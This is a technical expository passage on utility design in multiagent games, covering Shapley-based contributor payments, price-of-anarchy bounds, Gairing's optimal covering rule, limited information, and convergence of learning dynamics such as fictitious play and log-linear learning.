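*Compensation Design* (Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues, 2026) models an online platform with a fixed budget B to pay contributors. Each possible contributor i chooses whether to take part, at a cost cᵢ that the platform does not know. The platform observes the group S that takes part and gets a value v(S) from it. An extra contributor never lowers v, and adds less to a larger group than to a smaller one. Payments can depend on S but not on the costs, and can never exceed B in total.

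Anagnostides and colleagues found that an obvious rule, dividing the budget in proportion to Shapley shares of v, can leave a game with no pure equilibrium, and they construct a case with four contributors. Parallel, a startup that builds a search engine for AI agents, already uses estimated Shapley values to pay publishers and other sources.

Scaled to a budget of 60, the contributors' costs in one version of that case are 15, 10, 12 and 20. Alone, they are worth 20, 17, 48 and 41 to the platform. The value of a group is the sum of these amounts minus the overlaps, which are 2 between contributors 1 and 2, 5 between 2 and 3, 10 between 2 and 4, and 31 between 3 and 4. Contributor 3 always wants to take part. The others can go round in a circle:

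| Taking part | Next change | Payment for taking part | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 | 2 joins | 10.4 | 10 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 leaves | 14.6 | 15 |
| 2, 3 | 4 joins | 20.5 | 20 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 2 leaves | 9.5 | 10 |
| 3, 4 | 1 joins | 15.4 | 15 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 4 leaves | 19.6 | 20 |

The last change restores the group in the first row. Contributor 1 joins if 3 is alone and leaves if all four take part, so no group is stable. Anagnostides and colleagues show that this can also happen when every cost is a tiny fraction of the budget.

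This does not contradict the earlier theorems, because the platform divides a fixed budget B, the same for any group, rather than v. The Shapley value of a fixed sum is an equal split. Scaling the Shapley shares of v to fit the budget is a different rule, and under it the game no longer has a potential. An equal split would restore the potential but would ignore what each contributor adds.

Marginal contributions keep their stability here. Anagnostides and colleagues propose paying contributor i

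B · [v(S) − v(S without i)] / v(S).

Because contributions add less to larger groups, these payments never exceed the budget. For a contributor outside S, joining is worthwhile exactly when (1 − cᵢ/B) · v(S with i) is greater than v(S). This means that the function

Φ(S) = v(S) · Π (1 − cⱼ/B), multiplied over the members j of S,

rises whenever a contributor gains by joining or leaving. It is an ordinal potential for groups with a positive value, provided that every cost is below B, and a small addition covers groups worth nothing. The platform never has to calculate Φ or know the costs in it.

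In the example with four contributors, this rule has two equilibria, one in which contributors 1 and 3 take part, with a value of 68, and one in which 2 and 3 do, with a value of 60. The best group whose costs fit within the budget is worth 78. If no cost exceeds a fraction λ of the budget, Anagnostides and colleagues prove that every pure equilibrium achieves at least a fraction (1 − λ)/(2 − λ) of the best value, and this fraction approaches one half as λ shrinks. They also prove that no deterministic rule that ignores costs can guarantee more than one half. The potential Φ differs from the platform's objective because it also counts the contributors' costs against taking part.

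A platform can do reasonably well under Shapley payments even when no pure equilibrium exists. Suppose contributors learn by methods that, over time, do at least as well on average as always joining or always staying out. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that, under either rule, the platform's average value then approaches at least (1 − 2λ)/2 of the best value, as long as λ is below one half. However, the group may keep changing, so a contributor paid by Shapley shares may not have a steady income.

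## How good the equilibria are

Even when utilities are aligned with the objective W, agents can stop at a joint action that they could improve only by changing their actions together. W can then be far below its maximum.

### An equilibrium worth half the optimum

Suppose two robots choose among three sites, C, D and E, worth 1, 1 and 0. Robot 1 can reach C and D, and robot 2 can reach C and E. The best plan sends robot 1 to D and robot 2 to C, for a W of 2. Under marginal-contribution utilities, robot 1 at C and robot 2 at E is also an equilibrium, with a W of only 1. Neither robot gains by moving, because robot 1 adds 1 at either C or D, and robot 2 adds nothing at E or at C, where robot 1 already is.

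The equal split removes this equilibrium. Robot 2 joins robot 1 at C because it would get half of C's value. Robot 1 then gets 0.5 at C and could get 1 at D, so it moves there, and W reaches 2. However, the equal split did worse with the earlier sites A and B, where W ended at 10, compared with 14 under marginal contributions.

Two ratios measure this kind of loss. The price of anarchy is W at the worst equilibrium divided by the best attainable W, and the price of stability is the same ratio for the best equilibrium. Both are at most 1, and higher values mean less loss.

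| Sites | Rule | Price of anarchy | Price of stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, D and E | Marginal contribution | 0.50 | 1 |
| C, D and E | Equal split | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | Marginal contribution | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | Equal split | 0.71 | 0.71 |

A designer who knew the game could pick the better rule for it. *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* (Paccagnan, Chandan and Marden, 2018) assumes that the designer must choose a rule in advance, knowing only how a resource's value depends on its number of users. A rule's price of anarchy is then the lowest price of anarchy across all the games that could arise, so it is a guarantee for each of them.

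### The one-half bound

For a large class of objectives, the loss in the first row of the table is the largest possible. An objective is submodular if it has diminishing returns, meaning that a selection adds no more to a larger collection of selections than to a smaller one. It is monotone if an extra selection never lowers it. Covering sites has both properties. So does assigning vehicles to targets when each vehicle succeeds with probability p, because k vehicles secure a target with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and each extra vehicle raises this probability by less than the one before.

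In 2002, Adrian Vetta introduced valid utility games, which have a submodular objective W and utilities that meet two conditions. As Piliouras and colleagues state them, each agent's utility must be at least its marginal contribution to W, and the utilities must add up to no more than W. If W is also monotone, every pure equilibrium achieves at least half of the maximum W.

To see why, let a be an equilibrium and a\* the best joint action. Keep everything the agents select in a, and add their selections from a\* one agent at a time. Since W is monotone, it ends up at least as high as W(a\*). By diminishing returns, each agent's new selection adds no more at its turn than it would have added if the other agents' selections in a were the only ones present. Therefore

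W(a\*) − W(a) ≤ Σ [W(a\*ᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − W(∅ᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] ≤ Σ Uᵢ(a\*ᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ≤ Σ Uᵢ(a) ≤ W(a).

The second inequality uses the condition on marginal contributions. The third holds because no agent can gain by switching alone from aᵢ to a\*ᵢ, and the last uses the limit on the sum of the utilities. So W(a\*) is at most 2W(a).

Marginal-contribution utilities meet both conditions when returns diminish. Equal shares also meet them if a resource's value depends only on how many agents use it, because the average contribution is then at least as large as the last one. Giving every agent W itself violates the limit on the sum, but it creates the same incentives as marginal contributions, so it has the same equilibria and guarantee of one half.

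The guarantee improves when returns diminish less sharply. *Best Response Sequences and Tradeoffs in Submodular Resource Allocation Games* (Konda, Chandan and colleagues, 2024) measures how sharply they diminish by the curvature c, which is 0 if every user of a resource adds the same amount and 1 if late users eventually add nothing. When every agent's utility is W, the price of anarchy is 1/(1 + c). The best possible rule achieves 1 − c/e, where e is about 2.718. With a curvature of 0.5, these are 0.67 and 0.82. So agents that know W perfectly and maximize only W can have a weaker guarantee than agents with well-chosen local utilities.

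### What a second visitor should receive

In a covering problem, a rule of this kind gives each of j robots at a site a fraction f(j) of the site's value, with f(1) = 1. The marginal-contribution rule sets f(2) to 0, and the equal split sets it to 1/2. With two robots, f(2) is the only number to choose, and it can be set too high or too low.

If f(2) is too low, robots do not move to sites that others already watch, even when switching together would raise W. Suppose two robots can each watch several sites at once, and each now watches a different site worth 1. Each could instead watch the other's site and a new site of its own worth 1 − f(2). A robot that switched alone would get f(2) from the shared site and 1 − f(2) from the new one. That total is 1, the same as it gets now, so both stay and W is 2. If both switched, W would be 4 − 2f(2), so the equilibrium achieves only 1/(2 − f(2)) of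 that value.

If f(2) is too high, robots crowd together, as they did at A. For example, if one site is worth 1 and another is worth slightly less than f(2), both robots go to the better site, and W is 1 instead of nearly 1 + f(2).

The guarantee for two robots is the smaller of 1/(2 − f(2)) and 1/(1 + f(2)). It is highest when f(2) = 1/2, where both are 2/3, so the equal split is the best rule in this case. With n robots, the guarantee of the equal split is n/(2n − 1), which falls toward one half as n grows.

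### Finding the best rule with a linear program

Paccagnan, Chandan and Marden find the best rule with a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly. Two simplifications make this possible. First, a worst case needs only two options for each agent, its action at the equilibrium and its action at the optimum, because deleting the others leaves both joint actions in place. Second, only three counts matter for each resource: the number of agents that use it in both joint actions (x), only at the equilibrium (y), and only at the optimum (z).

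Let w(j) be the value of a resource with j users, relative to its value with one. The program chooses the fractions f(1), …, f(n) and a number μ, and makes μ as small as possible while satisfying

w(x + z) − μ · w(x + y) + y · f(x + y) − z · f(x + y + 1) ≤ 0

for every combination of x, y and z that n agents can produce. The first term is the resource's value at the optimum, and the second is μ times its value at the equilibrium. The last two terms compare what agents receive from the resource at the equilibrium with what they would receive if each of them switched alone to its optimal action.

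Adding up this inequality over all the resources, weighted by their values, gives

W(a\*) − μ · W(a) + Σ [Uᵢ(a) − Uᵢ(a\*ᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] ≤ 0.

At an equilibrium, the sum cannot be negative, so W(a\*) is at most μW(a) and the price of anarchy is at least 1/μ. Paccagnan and colleagues prove that the smallest μ makes this bound exact, so no rule of this form has a better guarantee. The program has n + 1 unknowns, and the number of constraints grows only with the square of n, regardless of how many resources there are or how many options each agent has.

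Vetta's proof is an example of an older method called smoothness. If numbers λ and μ satisfy Σ Uᵢ(a\*ᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ≥ λW(a\*) − μW(a) for every a, then the price of anarchy is at least λ/(1 + μ). Vetta's proof uses λ = μ = 1. The method bounds the sum of the utilities by W, which loses information when the sum is less than W. Paccagnan and colleagues find that its bounds are generally too pessimistic unless the rule is budget-balanced, and the best rules for covering are not budget-balanced.

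For covering problems in which f(j) never rises with j, the constraints reduce to a short list. The price of anarchy is 1/(1 + χ), where χ is the smallest number that satisfies

j · f(j) − f(j + 1) ≤ χ for every j below n, and (n − 1) · f(n) ≤ χ.

Martin Gairing found the best rule in 2009. It makes all of these hold with equality, so each fraction follows from the previous one: f(j + 1) = j · f(j) − χ. Starting from f(1) = 1, this gives

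f(j) = (j − 1)! · [1 − χ · (1/1! + 1/2! + … + 1/(j − 1)!)].

The factorial grows so fast that, with many agents, the fractions stay within bounds only if the term in square brackets shrinks to zero. The sum inside the brackets approaches e − 1, so χ must be 1/(e − 1), or about 0.58. The price of anarchy is then 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. Each user receives 0.418 of the site's value when there are two users, 0.254 when there are three, and 0.180 when there are four.

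This is the same fraction that the best fast central algorithms guarantee for the standard version of the problem, in which every agent has the same options. No algorithm that always runs in polynomial time can guarantee more unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Agents who see only their own options and the number of others at each site can therefore match the central algorithms' guarantee if they reach an equilibrium.

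A guarantee is set by the worst game, and most games have better equilibria. Paccagnan and Marden (2018), in *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation*, the second part of the same work, simulated 100,000 random problems with 10 vehicles and 11 targets. Each vehicle could choose between two targets and succeeded with probability 0.8. They found the worst equilibrium of each problem by exhaustive search.

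| Rule | Guarantee | Worst ratio in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 0.556 | 0.715 |
| Equal split | 0.568 | 0.744 |
| Best rule from the linear program | 0.688 | 0.802 |

The rule from the linear program also did better than the other two rules outside the worst case. For any threshold up to 0.95, fewer problems had a ratio below that threshold under this rule. The method doesn't guarantee this, because the program is based only on the worst case.

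### The cost to the best equilibrium

Gairing's rule improves the worst equilibrium by rewarding robots for visiting occupied sites, but these rewards can also make the best plan unstable. Suppose j robots can all reach a site worth 1, and all but one of them also have a site of their own worth slightly less than f(j). Once all j are at the shared site, each receives f(j), so none gains by leaving. W is then 1, although it would be nearly 1 + (j − 1) · f(j) if all but one went to their own sites. This example has no better equilibrium.

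Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden (2017) prove in *Multiagent Coverage Problems* that this is the worst case. In their model, each agent chooses one resource, and f(j) never rises with j. The price of stability is the lowest value of 1/(1 + (j − 1) · f(j)) over all j. It equals 1 only if f(j) is zero for every j above 1. This is the marginal-contribution rule, which has a price of anarchy of one half. Ramaswamy and colleagues also derive the highest price of stability that any rule can have for a given price of anarchy. The table gives values calculated from their formula for a large number of agents.

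| Price of anarchy | Highest possible price of stability |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.55 | 0.85 |
| 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 0.62 | 0.72 |
| 0.63 | 0.68 |
| 0.632 (1 − 1/e) | 0.632 |

Raising the guarantee by 0.032, from 0.60 to 0.632, lowers the price of stability by almost 0.12. A designer whose agents can find the best equilibrium, as some noisy learning rules allow, has good reason to keep using marginal contributions. If the agents might stop at any equilibrium, Gairing's rule is safer.

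Giving the agents more information about W does not necessarily avoid this trade-off. If every agent's utility is W, the price of stability is 1 and the price of anarchy is one half, as in the first row. But Ramaswamy and colleagues found one piece of system-wide information that does.

In the first example, robot 2 at E cannot reach D, the valuable site that nobody is watching. But it can take robot 1's place at C, and robot 1 can then go to D. In a larger system, such a chain of replacements may involve many agents. Each agent compares the value of the best site it can reach that no other agent covers with the value of the best uncovered site that such a chain could reach. If the first value is at least as high as the second, the agent uses the marginal-contribution rule. Otherwise it uses Gairing's rule.

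The only site Robot 2 has for itself is E, which is worthless, but a chain could reach D. It therefore uses Gairing's rule and gets half of C's value by moving there. Robot 1 can reach D directly, so it uses marginal contributions, gets nothing at C and moves to D. With sites A and B, a robot at B can reach every site that a chain could, so it uses marginal contributions and does not crowd into A. Ramaswamy and colleagues prove that this combined rule always has an equilibrium, with a price of stability of 1 and the same price of anarchy as Gairing's rule. They describe the extra information as minimal and easy to obtain, but a chain can run through the whole system, so robots may need to learn about an uncovered site far away.

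Another drawback of Gairing's rule is that W can be low before the agents reach equilibrium. Suppose the robots start with no sites and choose one after another. All of them can reach a site worth 1, and the j-th robot also has its own site worth slightly less than f(j). Every robot prefers the shared site, so W is 1 after the first round. The robots' own sites are worth about f(1) + f(2) + f(3) + … in total. Since f(j) falls only about as fast as 1/j, this sum grows without limit as robots are added, so W after the first round can be an arbitrarily small share of the best possible value. The robots begin to leave the shared site in the second round.

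Konda and colleagues prove that in covering problems, no rule can guarantee more than half of the optimal value after any fixed number of rounds, and that marginal contributions guarantee half after a single round. The guarantee of 0.63 applies only once the agents have reached an equilibrium. In their simulations of 100 random problems with 20 agents, the rules differed much less on average than their worst-case guarantees do.

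### Agents that cannot see all the others

Gairing's rule requires each agent to know how many others are using a resource. Suppose robot 1 cannot see robot 2. Robot 1 can watch site A or site B, each worth 1, and robot 2 can watch only site A or a worthless site C. If robot 1 is at A, it has no reason to leave, because A and B look the same to it whatever robot 2 does. W is then 1 instead of 2 for any choice of fractions.

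Singh and Brown prove that this limit is general. In covering problems, if even one agent cannot observe one other agent, no rule of this kind has a price of anarchy above one half, however large the system is. Gairing's rule then loses its whole worst-case advantage.

The limit falls further with more blind agents, which see nobody else although others can see them. With κ blind agents, all of them can choose the same site worth 1, even though each could choose a separate site also worth 1. If one more agent can reach only the shared site, W is 1 instead of κ + 1. *Optimal Utility Design with Arbitrary Information Networks* (Singh, Wesley and Brown, 2025) extended the linear program and showed numerically, for 15 agents, that marginal contributions match the best possible guarantee when at least one agent is blind. Singh and Brown then proved this for any number of agents, as long as the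 rest can see everyone except agents that are completely cut off. The guarantee is 1/(1 + κ), or 1/n if that is larger, where κ counts both the blind agents and those that are cut off.

So marginal contributions can be the best rule when communication is poor, even though they come last when every agent can see every other. Singh and Brown show that the rule keeps a guarantee of one half even with many links missing, as long as at least one agent in every pair can see the other.

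Keeping the full-information rule after some agents go blind does less harm when returns diminish more gently than in covering. Singh and colleagues tested resources whose value grows with the square root of the number of users. They gave 15 agents the best rule for full information, then made some of them blind without changing the rule. Its guarantee stayed close to that of the best rule for the new situation, though this finding is numerical and has no proof. All these results cover only pure equilibria, which may not exist under some patterns of missing links.

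With increasing returns, information about other agents does not improve the guarantee. Suppose n agents each have a private resource worth 1 and can instead use a shared one, which is worth w(j) with j users, where w(1) = 1. If all of them use their private resources, none gains by moving to the shared one alone, so they can stay at W = n when sharing would give w(n). If w(j) = j², ten agents get 10 out of a possible 100. Singh and Brown prove that no rule guarantees more than a fraction n/w(n) of the best W, and that giving each agent the value a lone user would produce achieves this under any pattern of communication.

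### Moves by groups

The two robots at C and E could reach the best outcome in one step if they moved together. *Collaborative Decision-Making and the k-Strong Price of Anarchy in Common Interest Games* (Ferguson, Paccagnan and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that all maximise W and can coordinate in groups of up to k. A joint action is a k-strong equilibrium if no such group can raise W by changing its members' actions. With k = 1 this is an ordinary equilibrium, and with k = n it is the optimum. A k-strong equilibrium always exists here because no group can improve on the maximum of W, but many other games have none.

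Ferguson and colleagues bound the loss by imagining that a random group switches to its members' optimal actions. Here is the argument for covering. Let M be the value of the sites covered only at the optimum, B the value of those covered in both joint actions, and L the value of those covered only at the equilibrium. If a random group of k switches, it covers each site counted in M with a probability of at least k/n. It uncovers a site counted in L with a probability of at most k/n. A site counted in B is lost only if an agent now covering it switches and an agent that should replace it does not, which has a probability of at most k(n − k)/(n(n − 1)). Since no group can raise W, the average gain cannot exceed the average loss, so

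M ≤ B · (n − k)/(n − 1) + L.

The optimum is M + B and the equilibrium is B + L, so the equilibrium achieves at least (n − 1)/(2n − k − 1) of the optimum. For 20 agents with two actions each, the table compares this guarantee with the number of times the agents must evaluate W in one round if every group of k tries all its joint actions (last column).

| Group size k | Guarantee | Evaluations of W per round |
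|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 40 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 9,120 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 496,128 |
| 9 | 0.63 | about 86 million |
| 20 | 1 | about 1 million |

By this bound, groups need nine members to match what Gairing's rule achieves with agents that act alone. Well before groups reach that size, trying every joint action of the whole system takes less computation, at about a million evaluations. Small groups can still be worth using to escape a particular trap, like the one at C and E. Ferguson and colleagues also give a linear program that computes the exact guarantee for any group size. This guarantee may be higher than the simple bound, and they show that designing the groups' utilities can raise it further.

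### What the ratio can hide

The price of anarchy is based only on the worst equilibrium, however unlikely agents are to reach it. Piliouras and colleagues object that, in the standard examples of congestion games with costs, the worst equilibria depend on exact ties. They prove that if agents smoothly adjust their probabilities of choosing each action, almost no starting point leads to such an equilibrium. In one three-player example, the worst equilibrium has the highest potential in the game, although the players are trying to lower it.

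Robot 1's tie between C and D has the same weakness. Robot 2 does better on average at C than at E if robot 1 sometimes tries D, and robot 1 does better on average at D than at C if robot 2 sometimes tries C. Robots that start by trying every option and gradually shift towards whatever gives them higher utility will reach the best outcome.

Other learning rules do lead to the bad equilibrium. Konda and colleagues break the tie by making C and E slightly more valuable, say 1.01 and 0.01. If robot 1 chooses first, it takes C. Robot 2 then takes E, and each would lose by moving, so W stays at 1.02 when it could be 2.01. Konda and colleagues also prove that when agents take turns playing best responses, and f(j) never rises with j, the guarantee on the outcome equals the price of anarchy. The risk of the worst case therefore depends on the learning rule.

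Piliouras and colleagues also object that the ratio can change even when no agent's incentives change. If a third robot always watches a site worth 98, the bad equilibrium at C and E achieves 99 out of 100 instead of 1 out of 2, though the first two robots behave exactly as before.

With costs, this sensitivity can invalidate a guarantee. By a well-known theorem, if each resource's cost is a straight-line function of its number of users, the total cost at any equilibrium is at most 2.5 times the minimum, so the price of anarchy (the minimum divided by the total cost at the worst equilibrium) is at least 0.4. The theorem assumes that the line is not negative at zero users. Real costs can violate this assumption. For example, a machine that takes 1 second with one user and 2 more for each further user has a cost of 2x − 1 with x users. Piliouras and colleagues show that, if such costs are allowed,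 there are games with two agents in which each agent's cost is 1 at the best equilibrium and any chosen amount w at another, so the price of anarchy can be arbitrarily close to zero. Yet in the same games, if the agents start from random probabilities and adjust them smoothly, their average total cost ends up at most twice the minimum.

This second objection is weaker in covering problems, where a W of zero means that the agents cover nothing of value. It still matters when a designer compares systems, because a ratio of 0.99 may only mean that the agents would cover most of the value whatever they chose. The designer should therefore also look at how much value the agents leave uncovered.

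## Whether learning agents reach the best equilibrium

Agents may settle at the best equilibrium, settle at the worst one, or never settle. The outcome depends on the rule they use to revise their actions and on how much each agent can observe.

### Taking turns and moving at once

In the simplest rules, agents take turns switching either to their best response or to any action that raises their utility (a better response). Both rules require an agent to know what utility each alternative would give it if the others kept their current actions. The finite improvement property ensures that such agents stop at an equilibrium, but that equilibrium may not be a good one. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes better responses as going only uphill, and not necessarily to the top. For example, the two people who would rather meet at the park than at the station never leave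 the station if they both start there.

Taking turns also requires a way to decide whose turn it is. Suppose the two robots have marginal-contribution utilities and both start at site A, worth 10, while site B, worth 4, is empty. Each would gain 4 by moving to B alone. If both revise at the same moment, both move, and the objective W falls from 10 to 4. Each would now gain 10 by returning to A alone, so both return. If they keep revising simultaneously, W alternates between 10 and 4 and never reaches 14, its value with one robot at each site, even though W is an exact potential of the game.

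Inertia breaks the cycle. Suppose each robot stays where it is half the time instead of playing its best response. Each round then has a one-half chance that exactly one robot moves, which separates them for good. The chance that they are still together after ten rounds is about 1 in 1,000.

### Responding to past behaviour

An agent can also respond to what the others have done over many rounds. In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1949, each agent counts how often every other agent has chosen each action. It then plays a best response as if the others were choosing at random with those frequencies. The agent must know its own utility function and see every other agent's action. Monderer and Shapley proved that in any finite potential game, the frequencies converge to an equilibrium, possibly a mixed one.

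The frequencies of play can converge even when the robots do badly in every round. Suppose the two robots use fictitious play and both start at A. Site A looks better to a robot when 10 times the other's visits to B exceeds 4 times its visits to A. Because the robots have seen the same history, they make the same choice every round, as long as they break ties in the same way: A, B, A, A, B, A, A, and so on. The share of rounds spent at A approaches 5/7. These frequencies are a mixed equilibrium, since both sites would give an expected 20/7 against a partner who chose at random with those frequencies. But the robots are always at the same site, so each gets 0 in every round, and W averages about 8.3 instead of 14. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* similarly warns people who train learning systems by self-play that when only the time average converges, the latest saved version of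 the policy is not the solution.

Fictitious play can also be extremely slow. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games* (Panageas, Patris and colleagues, 2023) constructs games like this one, where player 1 chooses the row, player 2 chooses the column, and both receive the number in the cell.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
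| 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The only pure equilibrium is the cell worth 11. Players who start in the bottom left corner and take turns playing best responses follow the spiral 1, 2, 3 and so on, reaching 11 after ten moves. Players using fictitious play follow the same spiral, but each compares the totals that their actions would have earned over all past rounds. At every turn of the spiral, the better action earns only 1 more per round than the current one and starts from a total of zero, so it needs as many rounds to catch up as the current action has points. If players keep their current action when totals are tied, they remain at the cell worth 4 for 28 rounds, then at 5 for 141, at 6 for 846 and at 7 for 5,923. They first reach 11 after about 4.7 million rounds.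 Switching at every tie only reduces this to about 2.6 million. Panageas and colleagues prove that the time grows faster than exponentially with the number of actions, however the players break ties.

More agents can make this even worse. *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) describes a game with n agents, each with two actions, in which fictitious play needs a number of rounds that grows like 2 to the power 2ⁿ. Trying all 2ⁿ joint actions would take far fewer rounds.

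They find a similar problem in a family of popular learning methods that includes multiplicative weights, where an agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(η × the action's total past utility). If the learning rate η is small enough, the potential never falls, even when all the agents update at once. But two agents can need exponentially many rounds to get near an equilibrium because these methods, like fictitious play, have a long memory. Gradient methods, which adjust the current probabilities in response to current utilities, can get reasonably close in polynomial time.

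Memory has a cost in computation too. With ten drivers and five routes, fictitious play in its general form has each driver average over the other nine drivers' 1.95 million possible combinations of routes. *Joint strategy fictitious play with inertia* avoids this. *Game Theoretic Learning for Distributed Autonomous Systems* sets it out in a few steps. After each round, an agent works out what each of its own actions would have paid against what the others just did. It updates a running average for each action,

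new average = (1 − ρ) × old average + ρ × latest payoff,

where ρ is either a constant, so that old rounds fade, or shrinks over time to give a true average. With some probability the agent then repeats its last action, and otherwise it picks the action with the highest average. A driver needs only the travel time on each route, which a traffic report could supply, and does not have to know who drove where.

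*Learning in Large-Scale Games and Cooperative Control* (Marden, 2007) shows that this rule converges to a pure equilibrium in potential games if agents are never exactly indifferent between actions. For the two robots, the averages lead to the same choices as fictitious play, and the inertia eventually separates them. The equilibrium can still be poor. Two people who both start at the station stay there under this rule too.

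### Learning from received payoffs alone

An agent often observes only the utility it received. A robot may know that it received 4 at one site without knowing what it would have received at another. In *Payoff-Based Dynamics for Multiplayer Weakly Acyclic Games*, Marden, Young and colleagues (2009) study rules for agents that have only this information and all choose at the same time.

One learning rule is for agents who all receive the same payoff. Each agent remembers its highest payoff so far and the action it took to get it. It usually repeats that action, but with a small probability ε it tries a random one. Since everyone's payoff is the same, all the agents update their memories in the same round, so the joint action they remember can only improve. If ε is small enough, they eventually play the best joint action almost all the time.

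The wait can be long. If our two people are at the station and ε is 0.1, they switch to the park only when both experiment in the same round and both pick it. The chance of this in any given round is (0.1 × 0.5)², so it takes 400 rounds on average. If ten people all had to switch together, it would take about ten trillion rounds.

When payoffs differ between agents, as they do with marginal contributions, a record payoff for one agent may not be a record for another. For this case, Marden and colleagues propose other rules, which lead to a pure equilibrium but not necessarily the best one. These rules work in all weakly acyclic games, a wider class than potential games. In a weakly acyclic game, at least one improvement path from every joint action leads to an equilibrium. If payoffs are noisy, the agents try an action over many rounds and average the results before deciding whether to keep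 it.

*Stochastic Learning in Potential Games* (Tatarenko, 2018) describes a method for continuous actions in which each agent draws its action from a bell curve and uses the payoffs it receives to shift the curve's centre. The agents reach a local maximum of the potential, which may not be the highest.

### Log-linear learning

Log-linear learning aims directly at the highest potential. Agents move one at a time, and someone picks the mover at random. The mover works out the utility of each of its actions, given what the others last did, and chooses aᵢ with probability

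exp(Uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)/τ) ÷ Σ exp(Uᵢ(a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ)/τ),

where the sum runs over all its actions a′ᵢ. The number τ is the temperature. At a high temperature the choice is close to random, and at a low one it is almost always a best response. Unlike best response, the rule always leaves some chance of a move that lowers the agent's utility, so the agents can leave a poor equilibrium.

In a game with an exact potential P, the long-run share of time at each joint action has a simple formula:

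π(a) = exp(P(a)/τ) ÷ Σ exp(P(a′)/τ),

where this sum runs over all joint actions a′. To see why, take two joint actions that differ only in agent i's action. The agent is equally likely to be the mover in both, and the sum in its choice rule is the same in both, because the others' actions are the same. The chance of moving from the first joint action to the second, divided by the chance of moving back, is therefore exp of the difference in Uᵢ, divided by τ. That difference equals the difference in P. If the agents spend time at the two joint actions in proportion to exp(P/τ), moves in one direction exactly balance moves in the other. The same holds for every such pair, so the distribution never changes. An ordinal potential is not enough for this argument, because the agent's probabilities depend on the size of its gains.

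As the temperature falls, a joint action with even a slightly higher P becomes much more probable than the others. For the two people meeting, P is 2 at the park, 1 at the station and 0 at the two joint actions where they miss each other. At a temperature of 0.5, the four weights are e⁴ = 54.6, e² = 7.4, 1 and 1, so the probability of the park is 54.6/64.0, or about 85 percent. The last column of the table gives the average number of turns the two people take to get from the station to the park, calculated from the choice rule.

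| Temperature | Both at the park | Both at the station | Apart | Turns from station to park |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 22% | 17% | 9 |
| 0.5 | 85% | 12% | 3% | 18 |
| 0.25 | 98% | 2% | 0.07% | 112 |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 0.005% | under 0.001% | 44,000 |

The outcome with the highest potential is the best one only if P follows W. Under the equal split, for example, the two robots spend most of their time together at A when the temperature is low, because that outcome has the highest P, even though another has a higher W.

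### The price of a low temperature

For people to switch from the station to the park, one of them must first go there alone and give up a payoff of 1. At temperature τ, the chance that a mover does this is 1/(1 + exp(1/τ)), which is 12 percent at τ = 0.5 and about 1 in 22,000 at τ = 0.1. A low temperature makes the park very likely in the long run, but it also keeps people at the station for a long time first. The wait is even longer if several agents must each accept a loss before anyone gains.

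Larger systems need lower temperatures for every agent to be in the right place at once. With 50 separate pairs of people and a temperature of 0.25, the chance that all 50 pairs are at the park is only 39 percent. But W, their total, averages 99 percent of its maximum. A designer who cares about W can therefore accept a temperature that often leaves a few pairs in the wrong place.

*Finite-time convergence to an ε-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games* (Maddux, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2024) uses this more forgiving standard and bounds the time until the expected potential is within ε of its maximum. Its bound is the first to cover all finite potential games with at least four actions per agent. The bound grows only polynomially as ε shrinks, but exponentially with the number of agents. Some exponential growth is probably unavoidable, since finding a joint action with nearly the highest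 potential is NP-hard in general.

The bound is far from a practical forecast. The formula gives more than 10¹⁸⁰ turns for five agents with four actions each, when the potential lies between 0 and 1, a single best joint action leads the next best by 0.1, and ε is 0.1. A central computer could check all 1,024 joint actions almost instantly. Maddux and colleagues leave open how much of the bound's size reflects slow learning and how much comes from looseness in the proof.

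Learning is much faster when agents are interchangeable. If 100 agents choose between two actions and only the number choosing each action matters, there are 101 distinct situations instead of 2¹⁰⁰. *Fast Convergence in Semi-Anonymous Potential Games* (Borowski and Marden, 2015) considers several populations, with each agent's utility depending only on how many members of each population choose each action. It proves that, for a modified form of log-linear learning, the worst-case convergence time is roughly proportional to the number of agents, even if agents enter and leave during learning.

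The formula for π also depends on agents moving one at a time. Suppose both people revise in every round at a temperature of 0.25. If one is at the park and the other at the station, they swap places with a probability of 98 percent, because each will probably go to where the other just was. In the long run they miss each other in 3.6 percent of rounds, compared with 0.07 percent when they take turns. *Revisiting log-linear learning* (Marden and Shamma, 2012) shows that the result at low temperatures can still hold with simultaneous moves, as long as each agent revises rarely enough that two seldom revise together. The paper also gives a version in which agents observe only the payoffs they receive.

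Agents also need less information in binary log-linear learning, where the mover compares its current action with just one randomly chosen alternative. Maddux and colleagues prove a time bound for it that is only eight times longer. The proof also holds with errors in the payoffs, but the permitted error shrinks exponentially as the number of agents grows, so it gives little assurance for a large system with noisy sensors.

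### How hard it is to find any equilibrium

Even if agents would accept any equilibrium, reaching one can take too long. In a congestion game, a pure equilibrium is a joint action where no single agent's move improves the potential. Finding one belongs to a class of problems called PLS (polynomial local search), which ask for a solution that no small change can improve. The hardest problems in the class are called PLS-complete. A fast algorithm for any of them would solve every problem in PLS quickly, but nobody knows of one.

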